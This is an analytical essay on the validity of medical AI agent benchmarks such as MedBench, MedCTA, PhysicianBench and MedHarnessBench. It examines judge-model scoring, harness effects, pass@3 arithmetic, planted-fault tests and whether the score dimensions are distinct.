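If two tests both measure tool use, agents that do well on one should do well on the other. MedBench and MedCTA, the benchmark of image tasks with five working tools, seem to disagree badly. Ding and colleagues report strong tool use by the agents in MedBench v4. MedBench v5 has two tool-use datasets, on which Ding and colleagues give these scores out of 100:

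| Model | Queries for information | Calls to clinical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.87 | 96.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.47 | 94.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.00 | 89.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.68 | 82.52 |
| MedGemma 1.5 (4 billion parameters) | 81.71 | 85.43 |

GPT-5.4, the best of the 18 models tested in MedCTA, got only 31.54% of the answers right. The two benchmarks tested different models from roughly the same period, so the tasks and the scoring are a much more plausible explanation for such a wide gap than the models.

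In MedBench, a judge model rates the text of the query or call that the model writes, whereas in MedCTA the software runs the call, and a malformed one can make the whole task fail. MedCTA's 31.54% also scores the final answer about a medical image, so a model that picks the right tool but misreads the scan still fails. More accurate labels would be "writing tool calls" for MedBench and "answering image questions through a fixed set of tools" for MedCTA. The small MedGemma model beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro at writing calls, which is another reason not to treat that column as a measure of how well an agent would operate a hospital's software.

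It is unclear whether the agents in MedBench v4 had tools. The results section describes systems with tools, memory and safety components, but according to the setup section, models generated text without tools or retrieval, in a context window of 2,048 tokens. If those settings also applied to the agent track, its "long-context" tasks were at most a few pages long.

The best comparison uses the same agents on both tests. Tang and Wang ran GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max on *PhysicianBench*, where agents work in a copy of a record system, and MedBench v5 covers GPT-5.5 and a preview version of Qwen3.7-Max. Averaged over MedBench's two tool-use datasets, Qwen scored slightly higher, at 94.6 to GPT-5.5's 92.3. On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 passed 38% of the tasks in three attempts and Qwen only 20%. Two models are far too few to draw a conclusion, but builders could easily run the same comparison with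 ten.

### When scores follow the scoring method

MedBench reports a score for each of its three tracks. The v5 column leaves out small medical models, which scored much lower.

| Track | v4, average of all models | v4, best | v5, range of nine leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text models | 54.1 | 62.5 | 65.9 to 69.2 |
| Multimodal models | 47.5 | 54.9 | 35.1 to 51.7 |
| Agents | 79.8 | 85.3 | 92.4 to 96.7 |

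The datasets and the averaging rule changed between the versions, so the rise in the agent scores doesn't measure progress.

In the v4 paper, Ding and colleagues link the high agent scores to the tools, memory and safety components around the model. On safety and ethics, they report that plain models averaged 18.4 and agents 73.4 "on the same tasks". But the paper also describes separate datasets for each track, with MedShield and MedDefend as the agent track's two safety sets. The 55-point gap could therefore come from easier questions or more generous marking in the agent track. Running the plain models on MedShield and MedDefend would show how much of the gap the agent setup explains.

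The v5 paper is more careful, and its results for the four executable environments support its warning against reading agent-track scores as reliability:

| Model | Agent track | Average of the four environments |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.49 | 74.49 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (preview) | 95.74 | 78.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.09 | 81.22 |

The order is reversed, though that may be chance, since the three agent-track scores are within 1.4 points of each other. Either way, scores that close are little help to a hospital choosing between the models.

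The scoring method probably explains some of the clustering of scores near the top. In the v5 agent track, a judge model alone scores ten of the eleven datasets, and the other, intent recognition, has an answer key. MedGemma 1.5 scored between 73.5 and 93.0 on the ten judged datasets and exactly zero on intent recognition. MedReason, another small medical model, also scored zero there and between 57.5 and 77.4 elsewhere. Both probably got zero because they gave their answers in the wrong format. But on a dataset of complex clinical cases that require step-by-step reasoning, the judge gave MedGemma 93.0 and the nine leading models between 95.5 and 100. This suggests either that MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters, reasons nearly as well as the best models or that the judge is lenient.

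The evidence that MedBench's scores match human judgment is mixed. Ding and colleagues report a kappa above 0.82 between the judge and clinicians on key tasks in v4, but a weighted kappa of only 0.32 between automatic scores and human ratings on 440 open answers in v5. The v5 human raters agreed well with one another, so vague criteria can't fully explain the low agreement. The two studies used different samples, and many of the v5 scores also count key points from a reference answer.

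Builders can test whether a score measures what its label says by scoring a sample from each dimension in two ways, for example with a judge and by running the agents' calls. If the agents' ranking depends more on the scoring method than on the dimension, the labels don't reliably describe what the scores measure.

### Planting a known fault

Another check is to damage a run in one specific way and see which score falls. Tang and Wang did this in MedHarnessBench, which combines 342 existing tasks: 100 from PhysicianBench, 135 from HealthAdminBench and 107 from MedCTA. Each task keeps its original pass rule, and seven process scores, each between 0 and 1, describe how the agent worked.

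| Dimension | What it should reflect | Planted fault | Average fall in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care action fulfillment | Completing the required actions | No evidence that an action was completed | 0.373 |
| Clinical resource competence | Valid use of tools and data | Wrong tool, parameter or use of a result | 0.087 |
| Patient-evidence alignment | Finding the required evidence for the right patient | Evidence missing or tied to the wrong patient | 0.109 |
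| Clinical workflow continuity | Correct order, recovery from errors, stopping at the right time | A gap between steps | 0.160 |
| Clinical auditability | A record from which others can reconstruct the run | Part of that record missing | 0.302 |
| Closed-loop verification | Checks before and after important actions | An action without its check | 0.095 |
| Clinical conduct boundaries | Respect for limits on access, scope and risk | An unauthorised or out-of-scope action | 0.312 |

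Tang and Wang scored a run on a dimension only if the run contained relevant evidence. For instance, an agent can show that it recovers from errors only if an error occurs, so a run without errors got no recovery score, rather than a zero or full credit. This rule scores individual runs fairly, but two agents' averages may cover different runs, so the number of runs has to appear next to each average. Tang and Wang also excluded indicators that could reward worse work, such as the share of retrieved facts that were needed, which an agent can raise by looking up less.

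For the fault test, the team inserted one fault at a time into clean runs, leaving the final answer unchanged. They guessed the fault from the dimension whose score fell most. The guess was right 75.6% of the time, with the three benchmarks weighted equally. Random guessing among seven faults would be right about 14% of the time. For every type of fault, the intended dimension's score fell most on average.

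Patient-evidence alignment and clinical conduct boundaries were the easiest to confuse with other dimensions. The method correctly identified only 46.2% of the faults planted in the first and 51.4% of those in the second. This is probably partly because their definitions overlap. If an agent reads the record of another patient named Maria Keller, it has evidence for the wrong patient and has also opened a record it had no reason to open. Builders could merge the two dimensions or assign every wrong-patient error to one of them.

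The size of each drop matters too. One planted resource fault lowered the resource score by only 0.087, so an agent scoring 0.94 would still score about 0.85 after seriously misusing a tool. Readers could easily mistake this drop for a small difference in quality.

This is a good test of the scoring code but a weaker test of whether each score measures what its label says. The people who designed the scores also designed the faults, and several faults remove the very evidence that the matching score depends on. A real failure can affect several scores at once. For example, an agent that misreads a date may then skip a check and place the wrong order, which would lower three scores.

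Even in ordinary runs, an agent may score well on auditability partly because it does little, since a run in which little happens is easy to reconstruct. On PhysicianBench, Kimi K2.7 Code passed 2% of the tasks and scored 0.343 for completing actions, but 0.961 for auditability. In a better harness, it passed 15% and its auditability fell to 0.867.

A more demanding version would plant faults in the agent's environment and let it react. Builders could make the record system return last year's albumin value or reject an order without a clear error message. Someone who hasn't seen the scoring formulas should choose the faults. The same method can test capability dimensions. For example, switching off the calculator should lower the numerical analysis score much more than the others. If the data understanding score falls just as far, the two dimensions overlap more than you would expect from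 their names.

### Separating the model from the harness

The harness can greatly change a score, even when a label such as "clinical reasoning" suggests that the score describes the model. To measure this effect, Tang and Wang ran eight models on all three sets of tasks, first in each benchmark's native setup and then in their own harness, MedHarness. MedHarness helps the agent gather evidence, track its progress, check its actions and stay within its permissions. They kept the model, instructions, tools and limits on actions the same in both setups, and ran each combination three times.

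Pass@3 rose in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and the share of completed subtasks rose in 22. The largest effects are bigger than most differences between models. On HealthAdminBench, the eight models scored between 15.6% and 34.1% in the native setup, a spread of 18.5 points. MedHarness alone raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 22.9 points, from 25.2% to 48.1%.

In all five combinations where Pass@3 fell, the subtask rate rose:

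| Model and benchmark | Pass@3 | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, HealthAdminBench | 26.7% → 10.5% | 54.3% → 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, HealthAdminBench | 19.3% → 17.8% | 57.0% → 57.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, PhysicianBench | 20.0% → 19.0% | 67.9% → 68.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, MedCTA | 72.9% → 72.0% | 55.5% → 58.1% |
| GPT-5.5, MedCTA | 71.0% → 68.7% | 53.4% → 55.6% |

Most of these changes are small enough to be chance, but the first is not. It can happen because HealthAdminBench passes a task only if every subtask is right. Suppose an agent has two insurance requests to complete, each a task with ten subtasks. At first it completes all ten subtasks in one task and two in the other, which is 60% of the subtasks and one pass. With a new harness it completes nine and five, which is 70% of the subtasks and no passes. The hospital now has two unfinished requests instead of one, though a developer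 may see the higher subtask score as progress.

The process scores need even more caution, because Tang and Wang built both the harness and the scores. MedHarness prompts agents to verify their actions, and the verification score rose in 23 of the 24 combinations. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on HealthAdminBench, it rose from 0.341 to 0.572 while the pass rate fell slightly. The pass rates are better evidence for the harness, because other teams wrote the rules for passing.

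With three attempts allowed, GPT-5.5's score on PhysicianBench rose from 38% to 45% when it used MedHarness. This gain may have made up for a weak native setup without improving on the setup the benchmark's developers used. They had reported an average of 46.3% for single runs of the same model, and allowing more attempts can't lower the average score. Kimi K2.7 Code's 2% also suggests a weak native setup, because the older Kimi K2.6 had completed 17% of tasks in the developers' own tests.

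Tang and Wang also compared MedHarness with three general-purpose harnesses, using GPT-5.5 on 20 tasks from each benchmark. The general harnesses raised Pass@3 in only three of nine comparisons, while MedHarness raised it on all three benchmarks. These results are hard to reconcile with the full runs. On the 20 PhysicianBench tasks, MedHarness raised Pass@3 from 31% to 72%, a gain of about eight tasks. On all 100 tasks it gained only seven, so the other 80 would have had to show a small loss. On MedCTA, it gained 18 points on the sample but lost 2 on the full set. One of the general harnesses also scored 0.025 for resource competence on HealthAdminBench, which looks more like the result of a faulty connection than of a fair trial.

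Benchmark builders who want to compare models should run each one in at least two harnesses that other teams developed. If the models rank differently from one harness to another, each score measures the model and harness together, and the leaderboard should name both.

### Why the MedCTA scores doubled

GPT-5.4 scored 31.54% on MedCTA in the original study and 68.2% in Tang and Wang's native runs. Most of the difference may come from the number of attempts. Ashraf and colleagues report accuracy per run, whereas Tang and Wang report success in three. If GPT-5.4 had a 31.54% chance on every task, its chance of at least one success in three would be:

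1 − (1 − 0.3154)³ = 67.9%

Repetition alone could be expected to add at most this much. Extra attempts don't help if a model always solves some tasks and never solves the others. Tasks surely differ in difficulty, so GPT-5.4 probably also did better per run than in the original study. The same is probably true of Gemini 3 Flash, whose score rose from 25.87% to 56.1%, when repetition alone could be expected to raise it to at most 59.3%.

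The harness is a plausible reason for the difference. Formatting and interface errors were common in the original runs, and GPT-5.4 did much better without tools. With fewer such errors, its score would reflect more of that ability. Rerunning the original harness three times would show how much each explanation contributes. Until then, putting the two numbers in the same table would be misleading.

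### Whether the dimensions are distinct

If scores on two dimensions always rise and fall together, the benchmark is measuring one ability under two labels. The usual check is the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they are unrelated.

Ashraf and colleagues offer a small example. A clinician rated 144 runs by four models on three aspects of clinical reasoning:

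| Pair of ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the evidence and completeness | 0.78 |
| Faithfulness and use of context | 0.52 |
| Use of context and completeness | 0.39 |

The team concludes that the three ratings are related but not redundant. That is reasonable for use of context, but faithfulness and completeness are closer to one dimension, since their correlation of 0.78 means each accounts for about 61% of the variation in the other. All three ratings may also partly reflect the rater's general impression, because someone who finds a run convincing tends to rate it higher on everything.

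The automatic judge had more trouble distinguishing faithfulness, completeness and use of context. It ranked the four models in the same order as the clinician for faithfulness, but its rank correlations with the clinician were only 0.40 for completeness and 0.20 for use of context. Even the perfect match is weak evidence, because two random rankings of four models have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical.

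Among the nine leading models in MedBench v5, scores on the text and agent tracks correlate at 0.81. This fits the suspicion that the agent track mostly tests written answers, although with only nine models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96. Among the seven leading models that took both the text and multimodal tracks, the correlation is only 0.29, which would suggest that reading images is a separate ability.

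Adding one weak model, MedGemma 1.5, raises the correlation between the text and multimodal tracks from 0.29 to 0.76, because it is far behind the other models on both. Scores on any two medical tests will correlate strongly if the sample mixes very strong and very weak models. Benchmark builders should therefore calculate correlations among models of similar strength and state which models they included.

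Factor analysis goes further and looks for a small number of underlying abilities that would explain all the correlations at once. It needs results from many more models than the 8 to 18 in these studies. With so few models, comparing pairs of tasks that differ in one respect is more informative, because that comparison doesn't depend on which models are available.

### What a score can support

Even a correctly labelled score supports only certain claims. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents*, separate three levels of evidence. The table applies them to some existing tests:

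| Level | What a good score supports | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model knows the relevant medicine and makes few unsupported claims | MedQA | Whether it can find the facts and act on them |
| Agent | The agent can carry out a task in several steps with tools and memory | PhysicianBench | Handovers to staff and the work of reviewing its output |
| Simulated workflow | The agent hands over, recovers from interruptions and escalates correctly in the cases tested | The χ-Bench runs with a hospital agent and an insurer agent | Time saved, staff workload, patient safety and outcomes |

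Their main rule is that every result must be reported with its level and not used to support a stronger claim. People often break this rule. A high MedQA score is model-level evidence, and GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply when AgentClinic turned the same kind of question into an interview. Despite its name, MedBench's agent track arguably also belongs at the model level wherever the model only writes text. The MedBench v4 paper nevertheless suggests that hospitals and regulators can use the results to "objectively assess AI models' readiness for deployment", although it also says that real-world risk needs prospective validation.

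Yao and colleagues propose short test episodes for the third level. Each has a starting situation, an event that changes it, a list of permitted actions, a reference decision and a scoring guide. In one example, a patient writes that their breathlessness has got worse since a change of medication. A static test might reward a clear explanation, while the episode checks whether the agent alerts a clinician and passes on the right information. The scorer decides before the test how heavily to penalise missed and unnecessary alerts. The design is sensible, but the paper has only four templates and no dataset or results.

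Yao and colleagues say that claims about time saved, workload or patient outcomes need prospective studies in hospitals. A cautious first step would be a silent trial, in which agents process real requests but staff never see the output and none of the agents' orders are carried out. Clinicians would then rate the results without knowing the benchmark scores.

Such a trial should compare more than overall scores, because with only five agents, a correlation between benchmark and trial results has to exceed about 0.88 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. It would be more useful to sort the real requests by capability dimension and look at each agent's failures. If an agent with a low score for numerical analysis also gets more of the hospital's dose calculations wrong than expected from its other scores, the label is useful to the hospital.
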